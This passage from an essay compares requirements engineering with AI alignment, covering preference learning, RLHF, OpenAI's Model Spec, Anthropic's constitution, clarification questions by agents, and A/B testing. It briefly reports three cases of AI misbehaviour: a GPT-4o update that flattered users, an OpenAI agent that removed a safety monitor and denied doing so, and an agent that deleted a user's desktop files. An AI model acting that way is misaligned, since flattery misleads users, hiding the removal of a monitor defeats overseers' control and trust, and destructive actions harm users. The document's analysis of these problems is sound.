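Gabriel thinks closing the gap between instructions and intentions is worthwhile, but gives several reasons why it isn't enough. An agent told to "do what is best for everyone" can't carry out that intention without some grasp of people's values. An agent that works much faster than people will also face choices that nobody has formed an intention about. And a person's intentions can be irrational, misinformed or harmful. This last objection, unlike Jureta's worry that engineers can't find out what someone wants, would apply even to an agent that had found out.

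The other targets have problems too. People's behaviour is easy to observe, but it is little guide to what they want in emergencies, and people may settle for less because they are used to having less. To work out informed preferences, somebody has to decide how to correct the preferences people show, and a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone. Interests have a similar problem, because stealing may be in a person's interest. Gabriel favours principles based on values, because they can combine respect for people's wishes with limits on harm, but this leaves open which principles to use and who should choose them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's account of values is too vague to use. It proposes defining values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are only a means to something else, so that researchers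 can ask about values by discussing actual choices.

These distinctions have had limited influence on practice. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a survey of the literature, found that researchers use values, goals and preferences interchangeably. It found no research explicitly aimed at helping people express any of them better, although requirements engineers have worked on a similar problem for decades. The training method can therefore determine the target without anyone choosing it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues point out that inverse reinforcement learning in effect targets revealed preferences, while methods that try to remove people's biases come closer to targeting informed preferences.

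### Training on ratings

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model writes several answers to the same request and people choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. As in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one answer to the other.

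The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. If π₀(y) is the original probability of answer y, training aims for

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where a larger β means a stronger penalty.

Raters don't have to explain what makes an answer good, so their choices can convey criteria they couldn't have put into words. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model using such choices, and people preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The ratings came from about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

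Developers can check how well a reward model predicts ratings that it didn't see in training, and others can repeat the check. But this only shows whether the model has learned what raters choose, not whether following those choices gives users what they want. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Small trials had suggested that users liked the update, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The ratings may have been sincere, but people can enjoy flattery without wanting an assistant that flatters them.

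Ratings also hide disagreement. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a payment assistant that pays at once, and 40% prefer one that confirms the payee first. The difference in reward is

ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

The reward model would learn the same difference if everyone preferred immediate payment but chose the wrong answer 40% of the time. If the original model took each action equally often, the trained model pays at once 60% of the time when β is 1 and 98% of the time when β is 0.1. In the second case, the large minority almost never gets what it asked for. The ratings also don't show how much each rater has at stake, so a rater who would save ten seconds counts as much as one who could lose her savings.

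Old ratings can continue to shape a model after what people want has changed. An assistant trained on ratings from before the wave of phone thefts will keep making payments immediately until somebody collects new ratings and retrains it. Raters also judge an answer before they see its consequences. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for robust alignment, because they may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive.

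### Written principles

OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, is closer to a requirements document. It describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, using firm rules, defaults that users or developers can change, and short examples of good and bad responses. It also ranks instructions by authority, so OpenAI's rules take priority over a developer's instructions, and a developer's over a user's.

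OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that even a capable model needs more than a short goal such as "be helpful and safe", because intelligence doesn't settle which trade-offs to make when people disagree about values. Such a goal would also leave the model to decide, for example, which content to refuse, and would give people no written rule to debate.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can exercise judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The foundation is faithfulness to intent, which OpenAI describes as "understanding and helping people pursue what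 matters to them" (quoted in Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

In the new text of its Model Spec, OpenAI warns against two errors, according to the passages in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). One is following instructions only literally, which will fail in situations the user didn't anticipate. The other is a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which replaces the user's judgement with its own. OpenAI's example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this possibility and help the user think about it, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would decide as the user's actual decision.

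In Gabriel's terms, this lets the model discuss a person's informed preferences but not act on them without her agreement. An agent that learned about the phone thefts could tell the bank's customer about them and suggest restoring the second check. It shouldn't restore the check without asking her, even though she would probably want it.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, treats the gap similarly. Under it, Claude should interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and attend to a person's underlying goals and unstated standards while respecting her right to decide for herself. The two companies differ more in how much they rely on rules. Anthropic acknowledges that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify, but generally prefers to cultivate judgement, because rules can't anticipate every situation. Mowshowitz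 contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action, and thinks the October revision may have widened this difference.

OpenAI's practical standard for a good rule is that, given a realistic request, one reader should be able to write a response that another recognises as clearly following or breaking the rule. This is the kind of repeatable procedure that Jureta found missing for intentional states. But it compares a response with the rule's text, so it can't establish whether that text expresses what anyone wants.

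Even that comparison depends partly on the reader. In one project, OpenAI had a model rank answers by how well they followed the Spec, and its rankings largely agreed with those of members of the public. However, OpenAI called the Spec "inherently underspecified" and warned that different models would interpret it differently. For example, there are many ways to interpret the principle that a model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum.

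OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, partly because training lags behind revisions and can't cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently elsewhere. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that a week before the October revision, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and denied doing so.

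Written principles can also go out of date because models improve, even if what people want stays the same. OpenAI once told its models to show their work before answering difficult calculations, but later models learned to do this in training. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that an update in August 2026 removed guidance written for models that didn't reason before answering.

OpenAI accepts that the Spec will always be incomplete and compares it to a constitution that needs case law. The examples are meant to serve as that case law by showing how to resolve difficult conflicts. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones are too easy because several principles support the same answer. Such an example can't show a reader where one principle gives way to another, just as twenty payments to familiar people couldn't show the bank's customer that she wanted a check on payments to new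 people.

### Instructions to agents

The remaining details come from the person using the model, and mistakes about them do more harm when the model can act. The October version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files on it.

That version requires the agent and the user to share an understanding of which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when the agent must stop and ask. For example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the agent replies with a short plan that includes non-stop flights, a hotel near Canary Wharf and a $4,000 budget. Before booking anything, the agent asks the user for corrections to the plan, which is in effect a small requirements document for the stakeholder to validate.

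Asking about everything would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and OpenAI warns that too many trivial questions could teach users to approve requests automatically. If q is the probability that the agent has understood correctly, L is the loss if it hasn't, and k is the cost of a question that would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

(1 − q) × L > k

Suppose an agent is about to delete old promotional emails and is 98% sure the user doesn't need them. If deleting a needed email means a loss of 500 units and asking a question means a loss of 1, the agent should ask, because the expected loss from deleting is 10. Archiving the emails by mistake might mean a loss of only 5 units, so the expected loss is 0.1 and the agent can archive them without asking. The 2025 Spec also recommends archiving here, because users can undo it. Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 revision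 lets users override the guidance on side effects.

*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) found that models often did badly when instructions were incomplete at first. The researchers split complete instructions for six kinds of task into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one message at a time. Across 15 models, performance was on average 39% lower than when the models received the complete instructions at the start. Putting all the pieces in one message lowered it by only about 5%, so rewording the instructions accounted for little of the drop. The models tended to guess the missing details, attempt a full solution too early, and then rely on that attempt even after they had learned more.

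*Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, by Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, tested whether coding agents do better when they can ask questions. The agents received shortened descriptions of real software problems, and in one condition they could question a simulated user who had the full description. Interaction improved performance by up to 74% compared with the short description alone. But the agents rarely asked questions without encouragement, and most had difficulty telling incomplete descriptions from complete ones.

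Models can fill in some missing requirements without asking. Yang, Shi and colleagues found in *What Prompts Don't Say* that models met 41% of the requirements that developers had left out of their prompts. At that rate, a model would meet all three of a task's missing requirements only about 7% of the time, assuming it meets each one independently. Underspecified prompts were also twice as likely to perform worse after a change to the model or the prompt. Adding every requirement to the prompt didn't reliably solve the problem, because the models struggled to follow many at once.

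The models in these experiments are more than a year old, and current ones can complete far longer tasks, so the exact figures are probably out of date. The simulated users were also unusually helpful, because they had the missing details in front of them. A real user may be unaware of a condition, as the bank's customer was before she tried the prototype, and so could not mention it in reply to a general question about what is missing.

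### How far the comparison with software goes

Unlike ordinary software, a trained model can supply conditions nobody stated. Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026) underrate this in *The Specification Paradox*, where they argue that language models don't infer an organisation's implicit objectives or resolve conflicts between stakeholders, and that better code generation therefore makes people more dependent on good specifications.

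Some of Sirqueira and Faciroli's own evidence suggests that common expectations need less spelling out than they assume. They cite a study of regulatory compliance in which GPT-4's accuracy rose from about 41% to 81% when it saw the surrounding paragraph instead of an isolated sentence. Two other models improved by similar amounts. Missing context made the models less accurate, but they could use context to work out what a sentence required. The prompt experiments, in which models met 41% of unstated requirements, also support this view. Sirqueira and Faciroli's argument is stronger for objectives peculiar to one organisation, where Shaw's doubts about unrecorded knowledge apply.

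They also identify a danger that grows as models do more of the work. If a model misreads a requirement and then writes the code, the tests and the documentation, all three may contain the same mistake. The program will pass its tests, and an engineer who compares it with the documentation will find no discrepancy. It would take someone who had talked to the stakeholders to notice the mistake. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers on building AI agents and found that testing accounted for the largest share of contributions and requirements for the smallest.

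A model can also influence the wants it is supposed to serve. Analysts do this too when they word a question, but an interview usually ends after an hour, while a person may use an assistant every day. If developers train the assistant on its users' ratings, training may favour the kind of influence that Carroll and colleagues describe. OpenAI tells its models not to say what they think people want to hear. The test in Anthropic's constitution is whether a person would, on reflection, endorse her reliance on Claude. This is sensible, but developers can't tell from usage figures whether she would, because someone who regrets relying on an assistant may use it as often as someone who is happy to.

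A language model can behave differently for each person, so developers can set a default and let users change it. This makes disagreement easier to handle when a choice affects only the user. For example, one user can get blunt feedback and another gentle feedback. A bank's customers also disagree, but the bank usually has to choose one design for most of them.

Defaults can't resolve a conflict between people over an action that affects them both. The Spec's ranking of instructions settles some conflicts between a developer and a user, but someone who receives an email from an agent, or loses money because of it, may have given no instructions. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* asks whether developers should consider only the user or also the preferences and well-being of others. Under the 2025 Spec, models were supposed to consider the plausible goals of third parties when interpreting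 instructions, which gives those goals some weight but doesn't let third parties take part in the decision.

### Intent or something else

In *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano defines an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. Such a system can still misunderstand a request, as a well-meaning human assistant might. The definition handles hidden and changing wants sensibly. If the bank's customer changes her mind after the thefts, a system aligned in this sense has reason to find out her new wish and act on it, while a system that pursues her request from March does not.

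Another reason OpenAI bases the Spec on human intent is that it sees benefiting humanity as its own goal, not one that its models should pursue independently. If models decided which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Basing the Spec on intent leaves more of those decisions to the people using the system, within the limits that OpenAI sets.

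Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues make the main case against treating preferences as the target in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that preferences don't capture the content of people's values. Two customers may both prefer to keep the second check, one because she fears thieves and the other to slow her own spending. Both would rank the options the same way, but they would want different things from a redesigned app. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that some values can't be placed on a common scale, and that a rational agent need not behave as if it were maximising a single quantity.

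Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align AI systems with standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. For an assistant that makes payments, one standard might be to confirm the account details before paying anyone for the first time. An auditor could check whether the assistant follows that rule without knowing what any customer has in mind. The rule would also have protected the bank's customer before she knew she wanted the protection.

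The proposal still relies partly on intent, because roles usually leave room for personal choice. A standard for payment assistants can't determine whether a user wants to pay her landlord tonight or wait until Friday, so the assistant still has to work out what she means when she tells it to pay the rent. The Spec already combines the two approaches to some extent, since its value of care includes following relevant social and professional norms. Negotiated standards would also need revising. If fraudsters learned to hijack the accounts of people's existing contacts, a rule that covered only first payments would no longer be enough, and someone would have to notice this and get the parties to agree on a new one.

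## Writing requirements as hypotheses to be tested

Jureta proposes writing requirements as hypotheses, so that each one is as easy to check as a rule an auditor can apply. A hypothesis here is a prediction together with a test that other people can repeat.

The bank's requirement "customers want to pay without a second check" might become "if the check is optional, at least 60% of customers will turn it off for people on their contact list, and will still have it off three months later". Anyone with access to the bank's logs can check whether this prediction is true, which they couldn't do with the original requirement.

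Jureta's main example is a venture that built an online market for road freight. It did the job brokers usually do, matching shippers, who have goods to move, with carriers, who have trucks. One requirement was that customers would enter the details of their own freight, equipment and drivers. The table fills in Jureta's record for this requirement, with invented entries for age, risk, proxy environment and distortion cues.

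| Field | Entry | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Customers will enter their own resources | Non-verifiability |
| History | This takes the firm less effort than entering them itself | Non-verifiability |
| Verification | A small group of selected prospects tries a prototype | Non-verifiability |
| Instrument | The prototype, and a questionnaire that observers fill in | Non-verifiability |
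| Age | Six weeks | Uncertainty |
| Risk | A 30% chance of being wrong, which would cost 200 units in extra staff | Uncertainty |
| Practices | How shippers, carriers and brokers arrange a load today | Speculation |
| Proxy environment | A carrier's office on a normal working day | Speculation |
| Expiry cues | Requests for tools that let staff enter details for customers | Expiry |
| Distortion cues | A carrier gives different fleet sizes in two interviews | Distortion |

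The four entries for non-verifiability let a second person repeat the test. Jureta therefore prefers a prototype to a written specification, because other people can watch someone use the prototype.

Risk covers both what will happen if the prediction is wrong and how likely it is to be wrong. Jureta expects this risk to grow the longer the prediction goes untested, because waiting is costly, so the team should run a first test as early as possible.

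To reduce speculation, stakeholders try something close to the new experience, in conditions like those where they would use the system. Meanwhile, engineers learn the stakeholders' work by doing it. On the freight project, this means working with shippers, carriers and brokers. Someone designing an app that coaches runners should spend time as a novice coach under an expert. Jureta admits that this is hard and slow, and that it depends on people willing to let newcomers in.

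There is no separate field for incompleteness. Jureta expects early trials to expose missing conditions, but a trial can do this only if it includes a case where the condition matters. If the bank's trial included only familiar payees, the wrong rule would pass, and the bank would have a record of it passing.

Jureta knew of no earlier work that attached these fields to requirements, but *Acknowledging the Implications of Requirements* (Boness, Harrison and Liu, 2005) is a partial precedent. It proposed that a requirements document should also state how much its writers know, for example that they are 95% certain they understand the requirements well. The proposal was mainly about making documents coherent and easy to understand. Jureta's record adds a test against what people do.

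### Two predictions about a freight market

Jureta does not report how many prospects tried the freight prototype or how they did. Even if ten tried it and all of them managed to enter their details, a quarter of customers might still need help. If 26% of customers needed help, ten successes in a row would happen about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰). The firm also chose the prospects, who may have been keener than most.

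Later, some stakeholders asked for features that would let the firm's operations staff enter details on customers' behalf. Jureta treats this as an expiry cue, because it suggested that those stakeholders no longer expected all customers to do the work themselves. But the request would make equal sense if the prediction had been wrong from the start. Repeating the prototype test could help to show which explanation is right, because if new prospects struggled where similar ones had once managed, something had probably changed.

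The venture's larger requirement was to remove the bias that brokers introduce into freight prices. The founders had noticed that brokers charged inconsistent prices for similar loads on similar routes. Jureta's hypothesis is that shippers will pay systematically less through the system than brokers historically charged for comparable shipments.

This hypothesis is easier to test than the original requirement, but it has a different meaning. Suppose brokers charged 900 for one load and 1,500 for a similar one, and the new system charges 800 and 1,400. Both prices are lower, which confirms the hypothesis, but they are as inconsistent as before. Prices might also have fallen because fuel became cheaper, so it would be more informative to compare the system's prices with what brokers charge now than with what they charged in the past. Writing this requirement as a hypothesis also doesn't give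 the firm an early answer, because testing it requires building the whole system and running it for its whole lifetime.

The prediction about self-entry has a different weakness, which is that a failed test doesn't determine what the firm should do next. In Zave and Jackson's scheme, a forecast of how customers will behave is a domain assumption. It is also a requirement only because the firm wants customers to behave that way. A scientist whose prediction fails should revise the theory, but the firm could revise its forecast, simplify the form, or pay customers to fill it in.

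### How often ideas pass the test

Websites and apps provide the most evidence on how well teams predict what will help their users. Companies run controlled experiments (A/B tests), in which they randomly give some users a new version and others the old one, then compare a measure such as purchases. *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) describes a test of six designs for a house-search box. Beforehand, 21 people guessed which would win, and three were right. Guessing at random would have produced three or four correct answers.

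*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) collects estimates of how often tested ideas succeed. The rate was 33% at Microsoft, 15% at its search engine Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% for search at Airbnb. According to slides by Dmitriev (2016), a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft made things significantly better, a third made no detectable difference, and a third made things significantly worse.

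More recent figures vary with what people count. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* gives a success rate of about 12% for the two parts of the company that run most of its experiments. Some of those experiments tested infrastructure changes that nobody expected users to prefer, so they were not failed predictions about what users want. Among the 318 past website tests that met the inclusion criteria for *Squoosh Bench* (2026), the new version won 137 (43%), the original won 113, and 68 were inconclusive. The older rates also use different definitions. A figure of about 10% for Google, which Kohavi (2012) quotes from the writer Jim Manzi, is the share of experiments that led to business changes.

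A low success rate also makes a positive result less reliable. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ideas help and the other 900 have no effect. A typical test detects 80% of real improvements and wrongly reports an improvement for 2.5% of ideas that have no effect. Testing all 1,000 ideas would produce 80 true successes and about 22 false ones, so about 22% of the apparent successes would be false. If the company repeated the test on every apparent success, 64 good ideas would pass again, along with fewer than one of the useless ones.

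Attempts to repeat an experiment on button design support Jureta's insistence on tests that others can repeat. The original published experiment, based on 919 website visits, found that rounding the corners of buttons increased clicks by 55%. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues repeated the comparison on three larger sites with more than 7 million users in total (*Power Analysis is Essential*, 2026). The increases were between 0.16% and 0.73%, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

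These success rates are only indirect evidence about stakeholders' stated wants. They mostly measure how well product teams guess which changes will improve a metric, and a customer complaining about something she does every day may know more than a product team. An idea can also fail because of a bug, even if users wanted the intended feature. And mature products are hard to improve because their makers have already found many of the best changes.

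Still, the rates are a reason not to start from even odds. The bank's three independent pieces of evidence multiplied its odds by 27, which took it from even odds to 96%, above the 83% it needed to go ahead. If only one in ten similar ideas had succeeded in the past, the starting odds would be 1 to 9, and the same evidence would raise them to 3 to 1, or 75%, so the bank shouldn't go ahead. If one in three had succeeded, the bank would be 93% sure and should go ahead.

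### Revising requirements after release

Jureta concentrates on early tests, but some conditions emerge only when people use the finished system. Krentsel and colleagues propose an assurance–revision loop for software that AI agents write. This loop uses evidence from real use to change the requirements, the model of the environment and the tests, all of which the agents' own loop holds fixed.

The loop starts when something weakens confidence in the software, for example because stakeholders reject what it did. The people responsible then:

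1. Save the evidence they need to reproduce the behaviour.
2. Work out whether the program, the requirements, the model, the tests or a safeguard has to change.
3. Make the change.
4. Have the agents build and test the software again.
5. Release it gradually, with limits on how many people it can affect, conditions for stopping, and a recovery plan that they have already tried out.

The second step matters because identical losses can have different causes. Suppose one-tap payment sends a customer's savings to a thief. If the requirements included a check on new payees and the app skipped it, the program is wrong. If they allowed unchecked payments to anyone, the bank has to revise the requirements. If they allowed unchecked payments only to contacts, and the bank had assumed that thieves couldn't add themselves as contacts, its model of the environment was wrong. Fixing only the program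 would carry the second and third mistakes into the next version.

Gradual release can begin with no risk to users. The team first tests the new version on recorded activity, then runs it alongside the live one without affecting users, then releases it to a small group, and finally to everyone.

The loop also includes questions to stakeholders. Before release, an agent can look for cases where reasonable readings of the requirements lead to different behaviour, and ask which is right. After release, it should ask when it meets a case unlike any that people have judged. Krentsel and colleagues would let the agent take only actions it can reverse if nobody is available to answer.

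They would keep what the team learns as "lessons", each with its supporting evidence, scope, owner and conditions that trigger a review. For example, a team might double a program's waiting time to cope with a slow web service. That lesson should lapse when someone fixes the service. This resembles Jureta's use of history and expiry cues, and it creates a maintenance problem. Krentsel and colleagues point out that earlier expert systems, which stored specialists' knowledge as explicit rules, became inconsistent and expensive to maintain. A bank that filled in Jureta's ten fields for 500 requirements would have 5,000 entries to keep up to date.

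Krentsel and colleagues are proposing a research programme, and they don't measure whether the complete loop produces better software than ordinary practice.

### Machine-learning failures as evidence

Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, apply a similar approach to machine learning, where a system learns its behaviour from examples and nobody writes out the full specification. They treat each failure as a counterexample to the claim that the specification and the domain assumptions together satisfy the requirements. Engineers search for failures, group them by the obstacle that caused them, and decide whether to change the training data, the learned model, the system around it, or the requirements and assumptions.

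They tried this in a driving simulator with a car that brakes when it detects a pedestrian. They varied the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction, as well as the weather. The original system consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to brake. The researchers then tried several repairs:

- A larger detection model was more accurate but slower, so the car still braked too late at short distances.
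- Retraining on 50 examples of failures made almost no difference.
- Retraining on 1,000 examples of child pedestrians cut collisions from 100% to zero in scenarios that had previously failed, in normal weather.
- Without any retraining, a rule that began braking gently at 30% confidence and braked fully above 85% cut collisions with children from 100% to 8%.

The 8% is two collisions in 25 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 26%. The failures also led the researchers to write down missing requirements, including limits on visibility, a maximum detection time, and what the car should do when it is unsure.

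Bennaceur and colleagues acknowledge that no real stakeholders took part and that they didn't compare their method with an ordinary requirements process. They also can't guarantee that their method will ever settle, because a repair can cause new failures.

Bennaceur and colleagues' method separates valid failures from those that occur outside the conditions the system is meant for, such as extreme fog. The distinction is sensible, since no car can brake for something it can't detect. But a team could also use it to remove failures from the record without making the car safer, for example by declaring all fog out of scope. The method leaves people to judge which failures are acceptable, and real stakeholders might not accept a car that can't be used on a foggy morning.

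### Who decides what counts as success

The same difficulty affects every method in this section, because somebody has to choose how a test measures success. Singh and Chopra contrast natural science, where the criteria for a good model come from nature, with requirements engineering, where they come from stakeholders' subjective judgements. The freight founders thought lower prices would be an improvement, but a carrier might have chosen a different measure, such as fewer empty trips or prompt payment.

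In a test reported in the 2009 Microsoft paper by Kohavi and colleagues, the MSN home page team tried adding three shopping offers, which the advertising department expected to earn tens of thousands of dollars a day. Over 12 days, clicks and page views each fell by 0.35%. To compare this loss with the advertising income, the team estimated the value of a lost click, partly from what Microsoft paid search engines to bring in a visitor. By that estimate the offers lost money, and the team dropped the idea. But the estimate reflected what a click was worth to Microsoft, so readers' annoyance counted only if it made them click less.

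On Microsoft's video site, moving an advertisement from before the first video to after it made viewers return just over 2% more often. It also cut the number of advertisements shown by more than half, so the change didn't pay for itself. A longer experiment would not have settled whether the viewers' interest or the company's should come first.

The success measure is therefore itself a stated intention. This is a serious problem for Jureta's stronger conclusion, that intentions should lose their central role, because the whole record depends on that measure. It is less of a problem for the method itself. A written measure is public, so a carrier can object to it before the firm builds anything, and once people agree on a measure, they can settle many smaller disagreements by running tests. But the agreed measure can leave out conditions and go out of date like any other stated intention,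 so it needs its own history and expiry cues.

### Gaming the measure

Any measure of success is also a proxy objective, so people and software can game it. The freight firm could make every customer enter their own details by removing its telephone help number. Customers who needed help would leave, and the hypothesis would appear true of those who remained.

Spotify has this problem with its measure of how useful its experiments are. It counts an experiment as successful if the result is clear enough to guide a decision. About 64% of its experiments meet this standard. Teams could raise that figure by designing experiments to detect only large effects, since more of the results would then count as clear. Spotify therefore also tracks the number of experiments, the share that find improvements, and the precision of the estimates as secondary measures, which companies call guardrails.

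The freight firm could similarly track how many customers give up and how many of the details they enter are wrong. This would expose the missing telephone number, but a guardrail protects only against harms that somebody thought to measure. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes choosing the right set of metrics as a key challenge for companies that run experiments, and adds that good metrics are not enough. Someone still has to look at how a team achieved a surprising gain, as did the reviewer who found that the key-value store wasn't storing anything.

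### What a trial cannot settle

Some failures are too harmful to discover by waiting for them to happen. Suppose unchecked payments would empty one account in every 100,000. The bank would need a trial of about 300,000 accounts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and each case would be a customer losing her savings.

Simulation helps test requirements without hurting anyone, as it did with the braking system. But a simulated test is only as good as its assumptions about the world. Krentsel and colleagues would require a stakeholder's explicit approval before an agent does anything irreversible, so that a person makes the decision when a mistake would do the most harm.

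A trial can show whether the bank's software respects a right, but the result may be irrelevant to whether the software should respect it. Suppose the bank found that reading customers' private messages helped it catch fraud and that hardly anyone complained. This would be good evidence about fraud and complaints, but it wouldn't give the bank the right to read the messages.

### The cost of finding out

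Testing also takes time and users, and small effects need a great many of both. With the usual standards of reliability, the number of users needed in each group is roughly

n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the measure and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. Halving that difference quadruples the number of users. If about 7% of visitors click a button, detecting a 2% relative increase takes more than 516,000 users in each group. The two Norwegian shopping sites in the study of rounded buttons ran their tests for 16 weeks.

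Large effects can be tested with far fewer people. To find out whether a simpler form would raise the share of customers who finish it from 50% to 80%, the freight firm would need only about 45 people in each group. The small firm is therefore in a better position than it appeared from the first calculation, provided it tests predictions of large effects.

Spotify has hundreds of millions of users, and more than 58 of its teams ran 520 experiments in a year on the home screen of its mobile app, but the company says it still struggles to test all its ideas. Singh and Chopra write that evaluation also often comes late, which weakens the link between a decision and what people learn from it. What stakeholders want may also change while a long test is running.

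The risk field can help a firm decide what to test. In the freight record, a 30% chance of losing 200 units is an expected loss of 60. A trial that would reveal the problem in time to avoid the loss is worth running if it costs less than 60. If the chance were only 5%, the expected loss would be 10, and a trial that cost 20 would not be worth running.

### Choosing what to test

The method works best when results arrive soon, many people face the same situation, mistakes are easy to undo, and those affected roughly agree on what counts as an improvement. The question of whether customers will enter their own details meets these conditions, as do most questions about layouts and default settings.

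Other wants belong in the specification as constraints that no favourable test result can override. The bank should never take a payment twice, even if a trial showed that a version that occasionally did so was faster and more popular. Testers should still try hard to make the app break such a rule. Human judgement is necessary when people disagree about what matters, when a decision is too unusual to have a track record, or when the system may be changing the wants it is supposed to serve.

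One request can need all three. The bank could require a check on every payment to a new payee, run a trial to find out whether customers prefer to skip the check for people they already pay, and have someone judge whether any loss of caution among those customers was a good sign. The bank would also need to name a sign that the constraint was out of date, such as a rise in thefts through contacts' hijacked accounts.
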